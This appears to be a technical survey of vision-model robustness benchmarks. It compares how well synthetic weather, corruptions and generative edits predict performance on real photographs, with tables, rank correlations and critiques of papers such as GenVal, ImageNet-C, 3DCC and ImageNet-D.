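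*RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on scenes where a robot might work. It sorts visual difficulties into material, viewpoint, lighting and geometry, with 16 finer categories such as transparent objects, glare and clutter. Of the 7,183 examples, 2,927 come from existing datasets, 1,660 from other real photographs and 2,596 from images edited with Gemini-3-Pro-Image and Qwen-Image-Edit.

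Each editing instruction specifies what to change and what must stay fixed. For some clutter edits, Wu and colleagues draw a red rectangle around the target, tell the editor to change only what lies outside it, and then remove the rectangle. Six trained annotators worked on the benchmark. For every edited image, annotators check that the difficulty is visible, the question still makes sense and the answer is correct. They keep the old box or point if the target occupies the same pixels, and otherwise mark the target again. This process takes more labour than Gen4Seg's method but permits edits that partly hide an object.

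After the edits, accuracy on matched questions fell from 51.0% to 35.5% for the Qwen3-VL family, from 53.5% to 36.8% for Qwen3.5 and from 64.3% to 40.1% for Qwen3.6. InternVL3.5 and Molmo2 lost less than a point each, but they had scored only 10% and 12% before the edits, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The evaluation had no control in which the editor processed an image without adding a difficulty, so some of the larger drops could come from editing artifacts.

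Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored highest of the 16 models on the full benchmark, with 58.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 46.2% and Gemini-3.1 44.8%. These totals depend strongly on precise localisation, because 4,360 of the examples ask the model to point to something or draw a box around it. A box counts towards the main score only if its IoU with the label is at least 0.95. An otherwise correct box that is 100 pixels wide and 3 pixels too far to one side has an IoU of 97/103, or about 0.94, so it fails.

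GPT-5.5 passed 80.3% of the box questions at a threshold of 0.5 but only 15.0% at 0.95. It also scored highest of all the models on multiple-choice questions about spatial relations, at 80.3%. Its low total is therefore partly due to the strict box test, which also requires labels accurate to within a few pixels.

Wu and colleagues also used Qwen-Image-Edit to repair difficult images, for example by brightening dark ones, before a small Qwen model answered questions about them. This raised the model's accuracy from 43.2% to 49.0%. Part of the gain may be specific to the benchmark, since the same editor had created some of its difficulties. The repairs sometimes changed details the model needed to answer.

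### Aerial photographs: adding the boxes last

In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) drew bounding boxes after all edits were complete, so the edits did not have to preserve them. They used Imagen 3 to generate overhead views of nine kinds of scene, such as deserts and cities, in different seasons and weather. They then edited some of these images to add examples of rare conditions, bringing the total to 5,453 images. Because the generator did not always follow the prompt, they used Gemini 2.5 Flash to record what each finished image showed.

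The edits often needed this check. One edit from cloudy to sunny weather also changed the positions and colours of the cars, and another from sunny to cloudy had no noticeable effect. Moved cars do not make the final boxes wrong, but they mean that a difference between the two versions of a picture cannot be attributed to the weather alone. The paper does not report how often edits failed. Editing made the distribution of scenes, seasons and vehicles more even, but nearly doubled the unevenness of the weather categories.

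Two vision-language models proposed 53,885 vehicle boxes, and human operators approved 31,519 of them, or 58.5%. Accepting or rejecting a box takes about a second, while drawing one takes 26 seconds. But the operators only judged proposals, so a car that both models missed has no label, and a detector that finds it is penalized.

*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) uses a similar order for training images of vehicles. The GroundingDINO detector draws new boxes on the edited images, and people correct false or missing ones. The class labels carry over from the original images, although editing can deform a vehicle, for instance by enlarging its barrel.

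Panev and colleagues trained three detectors on each of three real aerial datasets and tested the nine resulting models on the generated images. They counted a scene type as weak for a model if the model's average precision there, a score that combines missed vehicles and false alarms, was more than a point below its overall figure. Urban scenes were weak for all nine models, industrial scenes for seven and deserts for two.

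To test this diagnosis, they added about 2,000 real photographs of each weak scene type to the training data. Average precision rose by 0.9 to 13.4 points. For models first trained on the DOTAv2 dataset, adding the same number of photographs from unrelated sources generally helped less and often lowered the scores of two of the three detectors.

Panev and colleagues take this as evidence that generated images can predict real weaknesses. But they report gains only on the generated images, not on separate real photographs of cities or factories. The added photographs and the test images were also labeled by the same procedure, in which the same two models proposed the boxes. Some of the improvement could therefore come from learning which vehicles that procedure tends to label.

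## Synthetic weather compared with real weather

Synthetic bad weather can be realistic in two ways. The images can look like photographs taken in bad weather, or a vision model's performance on them can predict its performance on such photographs. Appearance is easier to check because it doesn't require labelled photographs of real fog or snow, but anyone testing a model needs the second kind of realism.

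*CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for software that counts people in crowds, compares the appearance of its synthetic rain and snow with that of real weather. Each severity has to fall within the 10th to 90th percentile of real weather on two measures of appearance. The paper notes that this does not test whether models would rank the same in real weather as in synthetic weather.

Testing the prediction requires scoring many models on both synthetic and real images. The comparisons with real or realistic images in earlier sections are not enough, because Kar and colleagues' After Effects images were themselves synthetic and Dünkel and colleagues tested only one network on OOD-CV's real weather.

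### Pixel-space corruptions and real driving photographs

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared scores under synthetic and real-world corruptions for segmentation models trained on Cityscapes. This dataset has 5,000 street photographs taken in ordinary weather in 50 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. For the synthetic test, they applied ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions to the 500 validation photographs at severity 3, because earlier work had found severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong.

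The test on real weather used ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences, which contains driving photographs taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. The "correspondences" are clear-weather photographs of the same places, which helped annotators see what the snow hid.

The table shows how closely mIoU on the synthetic images correlates with mIoU on the real ones across models.

| Synthetic corruption | Real ACDC images | Correlation |
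|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Scores on synthetic snow explain about 75% of the variation in scores on real snow (the square of their 0.867 correlation), but scores on synthetic fog explain only 12% of the variation in scores on real fog. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average across conditions that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real ones, but warn that this does not hold for every condition.

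The brightness result is weak evidence of realism, since the corruption brightens a picture, while night darkens it. A corruption's name is also a poor guide to which real condition it predicts. The frost corruption, which lays a picture of frost over the photograph, predicted real fog better than the fog corruption did.

The paper lists 26 combinations of network and image encoder for Cityscapes. If these were independent models, the 95% confidence interval would be 0.72 to 0.94 for snow and about −0.04 to 0.65 for fog, so the gap between snow and fog is unlikely to be due to chance. The advantage of frost over fog is less certain. Many of the models, such as the six sizes of SegFormer, are closely related, so the true intervals are wider.

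### Depth as an explanation for the fog result

ImageNet-C adds fog without accounting for distance. If a model's score in real fog depends mostly on finding faint, distant objects, this random fog tests that ability poorly. The weak correlation is therefore a good reason to try fog computed from depth.

Agnihotri and colleagues did not test depth-based fog, so their results don't show that it would do better. They leave 3D Common Corruptions to future work. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a related benchmark, tests object detectors on 3D Common Corruptions, but its comparison with ACDC uses pixel-space corruptions.

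The snow result also suggests that depth is not the whole explanation, since ImageNet-C's snow ignores depth too and had the highest correlation in the table. Severity 3 may not match the thickness of the fog in ACDC, which could have weakened the fog result. If the models had similar scores in real fog, small random differences could also have hidden a relationship.

### Scoring depth-based and generated weather

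A direct comparison comes from Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*. Their method, known as GenVal, generates street scenes in bad weather without using any photographs of bad weather from the target dataset:

1. They train a ControlNet on Cityscapes, so that Stable Diffusion learns to turn a segmentation label into a matching street scene.
2. They take the labels of the validation photographs and add a phrase such as "in fog" to each photograph's caption.
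3. The diffusion model generates a new scene from the label and the caption, and the label serves as the correct answer.

Forty segmentation models, all trained only on Cityscapes, were tested on the generated scenes and on ACDC. The tests also covered other sources of synthetic weather, including the simulator behind Foggy Cityscapes, which computes fog from depth with the same optical formula as 3D Common Corruptions, and TSIT, an older kind of image generator trained on images of real bad weather.

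The table compares the two meanings of realism. The correlation measures how well scores on each set of images predict scores in real fog or at night. FID measures how far the images are from real ones, so a lower value is better.

| Test images | Fog: correlation | Fog: FID | Night: correlation | Night: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Cityscapes photographs | 0.78 | 184.8 | below 0.43 | 236.5 |
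| ImageNet-C fog | 0.70 | 191.1 | – | – |
| Depth-based fog | 0.82 | 182.8 | – | – |
| TSIT | – | – | 0.83 | 254.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.77 | 163.3 | 0.85 | 180.2 |
| SDXL (a larger diffusion model) | 0.89 | – | 0.84 | – |

(The paper gives the night correlation for clear photographs only as less than half that of its generated images.)

Models' scores on depth-based fog predicted their scores on real fog better than scores on ImageNet-C's fog did, as the depth explanation would suggest. But scores on clear photographs were also a better predictor than scores on ImageNet-C's fog, and the correlation for depth-based fog was only 0.04 higher than for clear photographs. With 40 models, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.82 is about 0.68 to 0.90, so that difference could be due to chance.

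Agnihotri and colleagues' study lacks a baseline of clear photographs. Better models tend to score higher on everything, which alone can produce a high correlation. The study's average correlation of 0.759 may therefore be largely due to general model quality, with little contribution from the corruptions.

ImageNet-C's fog had a correlation of 0.70 here and 0.349 in their study, although both used real fog from ACDC. The choice of models probably explains part of the difference. Loiseau and colleagues included small, old networks as well as strong recent ones, and a wide range of model quality tends to raise a correlation.

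Synthetic images helped most at night, where scores on clear photographs correlated poorly with scores on real night photographs. Using generated night scenes instead more than doubled the correlation. Images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached correlations of 0.86 for rain and 0.85 for snow. About 500 generated images were enough for a stable result.

FID would have been a bad way to choose among these images. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had the best FID for fog but predicted real scores no better than clear photographs did. TSIT's night scenes had a worse FID than ordinary daytime photographs, yet predicted night scores about twice as well. Loiseau and colleagues point out that the different layouts of Cityscapes and ACDC raise every FID in the table.

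A high correlation for the overall score can also hide poor predictions for particular classes. In fog, the correlation was 0.83 for trucks and 0.73 for cars, but 0.27 for riders, 0.25 for motorcycles and 0.03 for walls, so the generated images would be of little use for predicting how well a model handles motorcyclists in real fog.

Loiseau and colleagues also used the images to calibrate the models, adjusting their confidence so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Generated images of the matching weather improved calibration on real photographs for at least 90% of the models in each of the four ACDC conditions. In rain, they improved all 40 models, but so did images of mixed cities, seasons and weather generated without rain prompts. Variety may have mattered more than matching the weather exactly, although the mix did include hurricanes.

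### Where depth-based fog misleads

Testing on fog computed from depth can still lead to the wrong choice of defogging method. *From Filters to VLMs* (Aryashad, Razmara and colleagues, 2025) compared methods that remove fog from an image before a fixed object detector processes it. It tested them on Foggy Cityscapes, with synthetic fog at a β of 0.01 per metre (a visibility of about 300 metres), and on real fog from ACDC.

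The table shows the detector's mean average precision in percent. DehazeFormer is a network that removes fog, and the dark channel prior is an older method based on the darkest pixels in each part of an image.

| Treatment | Synthetic fog | Real fog |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.95 | 37.32 |
| DehazeFormer trained on Foggy Cityscapes | 25.57 | 35.63 |
| DehazeFormer trained on other hazy images | 23.79 | 38.04 |
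| Dark channel prior | 23.69 | 35.08 |

The network that performed best in synthetic fog brought the detection score almost back to the 25.60 measured on clear photographs, but in real fog it did worse than no treatment. It had trained on the same kind of fog as the synthetic test, so its score there was bound to be inflated. Of the other single-step methods, six improved detection in synthetic fog, but only three of those also improved it in real fog.

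Aryashad and colleagues suggest that the trained network learned the uniform, "depth-independent" patterns of the synthetic fog. "Depth-independent" is incorrect, because Foggy Cityscapes does use depth. However, its fog is equally dense everywhere, while real fog drifts and thickens. Absolute scores can't be compared across the two columns. The detector scored higher in real fog than on clear Cityscapes photographs, presumably because the scenes and labels differ.

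Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, made depth-based fog look more natural by fixing two common faults. Depth maps filled in from laser measurements can place the sky only 40 or 50 metres away, which leaves the sky too clear, so they estimated depth from the photograph instead. Simulators also often give fog a blue tint by taking its colour from a blue sky. They removed this tint after measuring more than 2,000 photographs of real fog and finding it close to neutral grey.

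In 440 side-by-side comparisons, people preferred the new fog to an established method's 93% of the time, but detectors gained little from training on it. When Mohamed and Huang trained detectors on the synthetic fog and then on real fog with the usual settings, the synthetic stage hurt performance. Raising the learning rate tenfold, which makes the second stage overwrite more of the first, produced a gain of at most 1.2 points over training on real fog alone. The training results are only indirect evidence about benchmarks, because images that are good for training may not be good for testing, and vice versa.

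*FogDrive* (2026) presents a simulated driving dataset with three densities of fog and recommends confirming any result on real measurements before applying it to real fog.

### A jury of vision-language models

In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) compared the realism of synthetic weather on a larger scale by using other AI models as judges. They added fog, rain, snow or darkness to 40 clear-day photographs from ACDC using six methods. Two were the rule-based libraries imgaug and albumentations, which change images by fixed formulas. The other four were generative editors that follow a written instruction.

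Three vision-language models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged each edited image alongside its original. A model accepted the image only if the weather was convincing and the rest of the scene was preserved. The table shows the share of judgements in which the image was accepted. The last column gives the average distance from real bad weather, measured in a second test.

| Method | Accepted (%) | Distance |
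|---|---|---|
| Qwen Image Edit Plus | 94.8 | 53.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.2 | 57.8 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 85.8 | 46.5 |
| Flux Kontext | 62.6 | 99.9 |
| imgaug | 26.3 | 201.5 |
| albumentations | below 27 | 299.6 |

The best generative editor's acceptance rate was 3.6 times that of the best rule-based library. For the second test, CLIP converted each image into a list of features x. For each kind of weather k, Ruck and colleagues calculated the average μ and the covariance C of these features in real photographs, and then

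distance to weather k = √[(x − μₖ)ᵀ Cₖ⁻¹ (x − μₖ)]

With a single feature, this distance is the number of standard deviations between the image and the average. They then subtracted the distance to all the real bad-weather images taken together, so that features common to every street scene would count for less.

The four generative editors did better than the two libraries on both tests, but the tests gave different results for how close the best edits come to real photographs. The jury accepted 93.3% of real rain photographs and 91.7% of real snow photographs, compared with 93.3% and 92.5% of Qwen's edits. On the distance measure, real photographs averaged between 0.2 and 3.2, depending on the weather, while the best editor averaged 46.5. Ruck and colleagues attribute much of this gap to the source photographs, whose clear-day scenes differ from those in the bad-weather set. They also suspect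 that the features mostly capture overall colour and brightness at night.

### What a jury can establish

The jury's results are most useful for comparing editing methods. The top four methods ranked in the same order whether Ruck and colleagues used all three judges, only Gemini, or only the other two. They also found no sign that judges favoured editors from their own company.

The acceptance rates are less reliable because they vary by judge. Claude accepted 76% of the edited images and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 44%, although Gemini accepted 99% of the real photographs. Gemini may have detected flaws that the other judges did not. Agreement between pairs of judges, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.37 to 0.69.

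The comparison with real photographs is also uneven. Judges saw real photographs on their own and assessed only the weather, but they also assessed whether edited images preserved the original scene. Exaggeration may give edited images an advantage, because an instruction to add snow usually produces plenty of it, while real snow can be a light dusting that a judge misses.

Ruck and colleagues did not check the jury's judgements against people's. In a similar task, Aryashad and colleagues had GPT-5 and 12 people rate how well different methods had removed fog, and the two sets of average scores had a correlation of 0.94. This supports using such models to compare methods, but a model that judges fog removal well may not be as good at spotting fake snow.

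Even a jury that agreed perfectly with people could judge only how the images look. Ruck and colleagues did not run any segmentation or detection models on the images, and other results suggest that judging appearance would be a poor substitute for doing so. The rule-based libraries imitated fog best, with acceptance rates of 62% and 64%, compared with 3% to 19% for rain and snow. In Agnihotri and colleagues' study, however, pixel-space snow predicted scores on real weather well, and pixel-space fog did not. That snow came from different software, but the researchers note that it also looked unlike real snow.

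Nearly all of imgaug's rejected images had unconvincing weather but an intact scene. Qwen's images failed in only about 25 of 480 judgements, but in two thirds of those the only complaint was that the scene had changed. Segmentation tests reuse the original labels, so unconvincing snow over an intact street may be safer than realistic snow on a street where a car has moved.

### The same winner with different errors

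*Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (Zhi, Du and colleagues, 2026) directly compares tests on real and synthetic drone images, although it covers road debris and traffic instead of weather. The researchers used an image editor to add debris to real drone photographs, and people then drew the bounding boxes. They tested four models on 200 of these images and on 76 separate real photographs of debris. The F1 score combines missed objects and false alarms, and higher is better.

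| Model | F1, real | F1, synthetic | False alarms per image, real | False alarms per image, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.742 | 0.667 | 0.26 | 1.22 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.542 | 0.443 | 1.55 | 2.66 |
| LocateAnything-3B | 0.518 | 0.395 | 0.38 | 2.51 |
| Rex-Omni | 0.467 | 0.262 | 1.91 | 10.24 |

The four models rank in the same order by F1 on both sets. Gemini came first in all 10,000 random resamplings of the images, but its lead of 0.2 on the real photographs made it easy to identify as the best. The order of the other three was uncertain.

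The models' errors differed much more between the real and synthetic sets than their ranking did. The models found about as many pieces of debris per image on both sets, but raised far more false alarms on the synthetic one. LocateAnything raised about a quarter as many false alarms as Qwen3-VL on real photographs, but almost as many on synthetic images, so an operator who wanted few false alarms would have underrated LocateAnything by relying on the synthetic set.

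The top-ranked model also changed in a second test, which compared four traffic detectors. Faster R-CNN came first on 1,610 real photographs from VisDrone, a public drone dataset, and last on 446 synthetic images. Only 2.2 points separated first from last place on the real photographs, and Zhi and colleagues did not calculate margins of error for this test. The synthetic images also showed different scenes, such as fires, illegal fishing and water rescues, so the subject matter rather than the image generator may have caused the change.

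They separately compared the synthetic images with real photographs of the same kinds of scene and found that the synthetic images had too few small objects. In the water-rescue images, only 0.35% of the synthetic objects were as small as the smallest quarter of the real ones. On a benchmark with so few small objects, a detector's ability to find distant swimmers has little effect on its score, even if the water looks natural.

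## Whether realistic corruptions rank models differently

Low scores on a realistic corruption benchmark don't by themselves show that it ranks models differently from an older one. If ten classifiers each score 20 points lower on the new benchmark, their ranking stays the same. The ranking can change only if some models lose more than others.

### Comparing two rankings

*Spearman's rank correlation*, written ρ (rho), compares the order of the models on two benchmarks and ignores their actual scores. Each model gets a rank on each benchmark, with 1 for the best. If n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, then

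ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n · (n² − 1))

The result is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

Suppose four models score 80, 75, 70 and 60% on clear photographs and 50, 45, 40 and 30% in fog. Every model loses 30 points, but the order stays the same, so Spearman's ρ is 1. If the second model had scored 52% in fog, it would have overtaken the first. Those two models would each have shifted by one rank (d = 1), and ρ would be 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

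Swapping two models lowers ρ by the same amount whether their scores differ by 0.1 points or by 10. The value of ρ also depends on which models are compared. Adding a fifth model that comes last on both benchmarks would raise ρ from 0.8 to 0.9, even though the benchmarks would still rank different models first.

### Pixel-space and depth-based corruptions

Kar and colleagues found similar general trends on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-3DCC, but noted two differences. ANT, which trains a network on noise designed to mislead it, had a better mCE than AugMix on ImageNet-C, but the two performed about equally on ImageNet-3DCC. DeepAugment distorts training images by passing them through a randomly altered image-processing network, and adding AugMix to it helped much more on ImageNet-C than on ImageNet-3DCC.

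In both cases the gap between two methods shrank, but neither method overtook the other. The share of noise corruptions hardly changes between the benchmarks, from three of 15 in ImageNet-C to two of 12 in ImageNet-3DCC, so it is unlikely to explain why ANT lost its lead.

The paper's surface-normal results allow a more exact comparison. Seven models have published errors on both ImageNet-C's corruptions and 3DCC, applied to the same photographs, and the two sets rank the models identically (ρ = 1). After Effects refocusing gives nearly the same order (ρ = 0.96), with only the top two models swapped. On the ordinary photographs of OASIS, ρ falls to 0.50. Part of that drop comes from a model trained on OASIS, which ranks fourth on OASIS and last on the corruptions. Without that model, ρ is 0.66.

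These seven models are easy to rank consistently because the worst has almost three times the error of the best. Still, the result qualifies Kar and colleagues' finding that the two sets of corruptions overlap little, because two corruptions can damage different photographs and yet lead to the same choice of model.

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* provides a larger comparison. It tested 61 object detectors on both kinds of corruption, using photographs from COCO, and reports a high positive correlation between them. It also found that detectors with better scores on clean images generally had better scores on corrupted ones, which could explain much of the agreement. A *partial correlation* removes the effect of clean accuracy:

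partial r = (r₂₃ − r₂c · r₃c) / √[(1 − r₂c²) · (1 − r₃c²)]

Here r₂₃ is the correlation between scores on pixel-space (2D) and 3D corruptions, and r₂c and r₃c are the correlations of those two sets of scores with scores on clean images. Suppose r₂c and r₃c are both 0.9. If r₂₃ is 0.81, the partial correlation is 0, so clean accuracy alone accounts for the agreement. If r₂₃ is 0.9, the partial correlation is 0.47.

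The detectors failed almost completely on three of the 3D corruptions: the two motion blurs and the depth-based fog. The paper's main measure of robustness is a detector's lowest score under any corruption at severity 3, so if a detector fails on all three, the other corruptions don't affect its result. When nearly every detector scores close to zero, tiny differences decide the ranking. The paper defends including these corruptions because they are very realistic, but a realistic type of blur can still be unrealistically strong. Its findings reportedly also hold for average scores, which this problem affects less.

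### Five ways to train a ResNet-50

The most striking disagreement comes from Zhang and colleagues, who used both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-D to test an ordinary ResNet-50 and four versions trained to be more robust. Lower mCE and higher accuracy are better. SIN means training on stylised images.

| Training | ImageNet-C mCE | Rank | ImageNet-D accuracy (%) | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.74 | 5 | 10.22 | 1 | 16 |
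| SIN | 78.45 | 4 | 8.81 | 4 | 0 |
| AugMix | 74.70 | 2 | 8.75 | 5 | 9 |
| ANT | 76.74 | 3 | 10.09 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepAugment | 70.31 | 1 | 9.37 | 3 | 4 |

The squared rank differences add up to 30, so ρ is 1 − 180/120, or −0.5. The ordinary network ranks last on ImageNet-C and first on ImageNet-D. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-C does not accurately represent robustness in their setting.

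Five models are too few to establish a negative relationship. Of their 120 possible orders, 54 give a ρ of −0.5 or lower, or 0.5 or higher, so a correlation at least this far from zero would arise by chance 45% of the time. The correlation also depends on the ordinary network, since ρ is 0 among the four robust versions alone.

Some of the gaps on ImageNet-D are too small to give a reliable order. For a model that gets 10% of 4,835 images right, the standard error is

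√(0.1 × 0.9 / 4,835) = 0.43 percentage points

The standard error of the difference between two such models is about 0.6 points, which slightly overstates the uncertainty if the models tend to get the same images right. A difference therefore has to be about 1.2 points to stand out clearly, and only four of the ten pairs differ by that much. The ordinary network and ANT are probably better than SIN and AugMix, while DeepAugment could belong with either pair. SIN leads AugMix by about three images. The calculation also ignores random variation between training runs, since each method was tested with a single network.

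The ImageNet-C column is also uncertain. AugMix ranks ahead of ANT in this table, but Kar and colleagues found the reverse on ImageNet-C. The two papers may have used different versions of ANT or different sets of classes. Zhang and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 has an mCE of 81.74, compared with the usual 76.7, which suggests that they measured it on only some of the classes. If this pair were in Kar and colleagues' order, ρ would be −0.2 instead of −0.5.

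### What the selection of images does to the order

The ordinary network in the table is presumably a separately trained copy of the ResNet-50 that helped select ImageNet-D's images. It probably shares more errors with that ResNet-50 than a network trained on distorted images does. That should have put it at a disadvantage, but it still came first, so this selection bias doesn't explain the result.

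Selecting images that certain models get wrong can also change how other models rank. Suppose the selecting models all fail on 50 images in a pool of 1,000. Model A gets 940 of the whole pool right, including five of the 50. Model B gets 950 right, including four of the 50. B is more accurate on the whole pool, but A is more accurate on the selected images, at 10% to B's 8%. Without the five networks' accuracy on the whole pool, we cannot tell whether the robust versions were worse on generated images in general or only on the small selected set.

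Results from Mofayezi and Medghalchi suggest that generated content alone does not cause the reversal. They tested three of the same training methods on photographs edited by a diffusion model, without selecting the images that classifiers got wrong. Averaged over the five kinds of edit, AugMix reached 57.5%, SIN 54.7% and the ordinary ResNet-50 52.8%. This is the same order as on ImageNet-C and the reverse of the order on ImageNet-D. The two generative tests also differ in that one edits photographs and the other creates new images.

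Models also rank differently on ImageNet-D when a larger set is compared. Zhang and colleagues list 17 classifiers trained on labelled images, excluding the CLIP models and the chatbots. These 17 rank almost identically on ImageNet and on ObjectNet's real, unusual photographs (ρ = 0.99). Their ranks on ImageNet-D correlate less closely with those on ImageNet (ρ = 0.64) and ObjectNet (ρ = 0.70). Wide ResNet-50 changes rank the most, falling from fourth on ImageNet to 13th on ImageNet-D. It is a wider version of one of the models used to select ImageNet-D's images, so it may share many of that model's errors.

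### Convolutional networks or transformers

Results from the generative benchmarks also appear to conflict on which type of network is more robust. Mofayezi and Medghalchi's results favoured convolutional networks, while Dünkel and colleagues found DeiT3, a modern transformer, more robust than the convolutional ConvNeXt. In *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, transformers were more robust at segmentation and detection, although one ConvNeXt did about as well as the transformers at detection.

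The first two conflict much less on the architectures they share. The table gives the average accuracy over the five kinds of edit, the share of the original accuracy that remains, and the two error scores from CNS-Bench.

| Model | Text-guided edits, accuracy (%) | Accuracy kept | CNS-Bench mCE | CNS-Bench relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 64.3 | 78% | 35.9 | 68.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 62.9 | 77% | 49.8 | 79.0 |
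| ViT-B/16 | 60.9 | 76% | 56.9 | 92.6 |

The order is the same in all four columns. This agreement is modest evidence because the gaps on the text-guided edits are only 1 to 2 points, and the two papers may have used differently trained copies of each network. But these results can be explained without a special effect of snow, paint or wood on transformers. The papers reach opposite conclusions mainly because each tested models that the other did not. The text-guided study includes two Swin transformers, which did worse than ConvNeXt, but it lacks DeiT3. CNS-Bench includes DeiT3 but no Swin transformer.

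Accuracy on unedited images explains part of the remaining difference. The 24 models in the text-guided study rank in nearly the same order on the edited photographs as on the originals (ρ = 0.95). Most of the disagreement is near the top, where the two Swin transformers drop from first and second to sixth and seventh after editing. Comparing models by how much accuracy they lose to editing therefore shows a clear difference between Swin and ConvNeXt, even though the overall ranking changes little.

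Model rankings also depend on the choice of score. For the five main architectures in CNS-Bench, the rankings by mCE and relative mCE have a correlation of only ρ = 0.7, although both scores are computed from the same answers to the same images. ConvNeXt ranks first by mCE but third by relative mCE, which counts only the errors added by corruption. Two benchmarks' rankings could therefore differ this much solely because of their scoring formulas.

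The kind of edit seems to affect how transformers rank on ImageNet-D. Among the 17 classifiers, the three vision transformers rank sixth, 13th and 16th on unusual backgrounds, but second, fourth and joint sixth on unusual materials. The same program generated both sets of images, and the same four models selected them. Across all 17 classifiers, the rank correlation (ρ) between backgrounds and materials is only 0.43. Chance lowers this figure somewhat, since only 573 images show unusual materials, but a single statement about transformers and "realistic" images would hide a large difference between the two kinds of edit.

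### The 2021 study of overlapping corruptions

These differences between backgrounds and materials raise the possibility that realistic benchmarks rank models differently mainly because they test different kinds of change. Laugros and colleagues studied that effect in 2021, using only pixel-space corruptions.

Their six groups of corruptions rest on an overlap score for each pair. To calculate it, they trained three copies of a ResNet-18: one on clean images, one on images with the first corruption and one on images with the second. Let R be a network's accuracy on corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones. For each corruption, they calculated

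share of protection = (R after training on the other corruption − R without) / (R after training on this corruption − R without)

The overlap score is the average of the two shares, or 0 if that average is negative. Suppose training on defocus blur raises R on motion blur from 0.4 to 0.55, while training on motion blur itself raises it to 0.7. The gains are 0.15 and 0.30, so the share is 0.15/0.30, or 0.5. If the share in the other direction is 0.7, the overlap score is 0.6.

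A clustering algorithm then grouped corruptions with similar patterns of overlap. Five of the six groups have a recognisable theme (spatial transformations, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artifacts and colour distortions), and the sixth is mixed.

The researchers built small benchmarks from these groups and compared them with five sets of real images, including ObjectNet. For each benchmark, they calculated the correlation between the accuracy models lost on it and the accuracy they lost on the real images. They used Pearson correlation rather than Spearman's ρ. The table shows the averages over the five sets.

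| Corruptions in the benchmark | Groups covered | Correlation with real images |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.668 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.694 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.716 |
| 12 | 6 | 0.740 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.748 |

Balance mattered about as much as coverage. The 12-corruption benchmarks in the table have two corruptions from each group. When the researchers made them as unbalanced as possible, with seven corruptions from one group and one from each of the others, the correlation fell from 0.740 to 0.680. ImageNet-C scored 0.702, below the best of these benchmarks. However, it predicted results slightly better on ObjectNet (0.807 versus 0.796) and clearly better on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected version of the ordinary ImageNet test set (0.857 versus 0.785).

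The choice of corruptions alone changed the average correlation by 0.08. ImageNet-3DCC differs from ImageNet-C in its choice of corruptions as well as its use of depth. It has no snow or frost, and a quarter of its corruptions are video faults. If it ranks some models differently, the different mix of corruptions could be the reason.

### Crude and realistic versions of the same change

Zhang and colleagues' results allow a rough test of this idea because they also include two older benchmarks with crude versions of the changes in ImageNet-D. ImageNet-9 pastes objects onto other backgrounds, and Stylized-ImageNet gives photographs new textures. The table shows the rank correlations for the same 17 classifiers.

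| Test set | With ImageNet-D backgrounds | With ImageNet-D textures |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| ImageNet-9 (pasted backgrounds) | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Stylized-ImageNet (altered textures) | 0.38 | 0.76 |

Crude background changes rank the models more like ImageNet-D's backgrounds than ordinary photographs do, while crude textures give a poor match. We would expect this if the kind of change mattered more than its realism. The texture results support that explanation less well, since the ranking on Stylized-ImageNet is no closer to the ranking on ImageNet-D's textures than the ranking on ordinary photographs is. With only 17 models, many from the same families, the difference between 0.57 and 0.78 could also be due to chance.

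Severity also complicates comparisons between benchmarks, because model rankings can change with the strength of a single corruption. Dünkel and colleagues found this even for ImageNet-C's contrast filter. ImageNet-D has no severity scale, so nobody can match its strength to that of an older benchmark. 3DCC and ImageNet-C have matched severities, but even these are not equally hard for a model.

A cleaner test of realism would use corruptions that exist both with and without depth, such as refocusing by depth and ordinary defocus blur, or depth-based and uniform motion blur. Testers would apply both versions to the same photographs at several strengths and rank the same models on each. If the rankings still differed at strengths where the models' average accuracy was the same on both versions, depth would be the likely cause. The comparison of simulated fog with real fog from ACDC comes closest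 to this design, though depth-based fog was barely a better guide to results in real fog than clear photographs were.

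## When the label of a generated image is wrong

A model's rank on a generated benchmark means little if many of the images don't show what their labels name. ImageNet's photographs can have wrong labels too, because people labelled them and people make mistakes in long, tedious work. In *Leaving Reality to Imagination*, Bansal and Grover (2023) asked 20 students whether a few ImageNet photographs contained the labelled object, and 4% of the answers were "no".

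Heavy fog or blur can also hide an object, such as a distant tree trunk. The label "tree" is still true of the scene, but nobody could work it out from the picture. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that such hiding is why generated fog lowered accuracy more than generated rain or snow.

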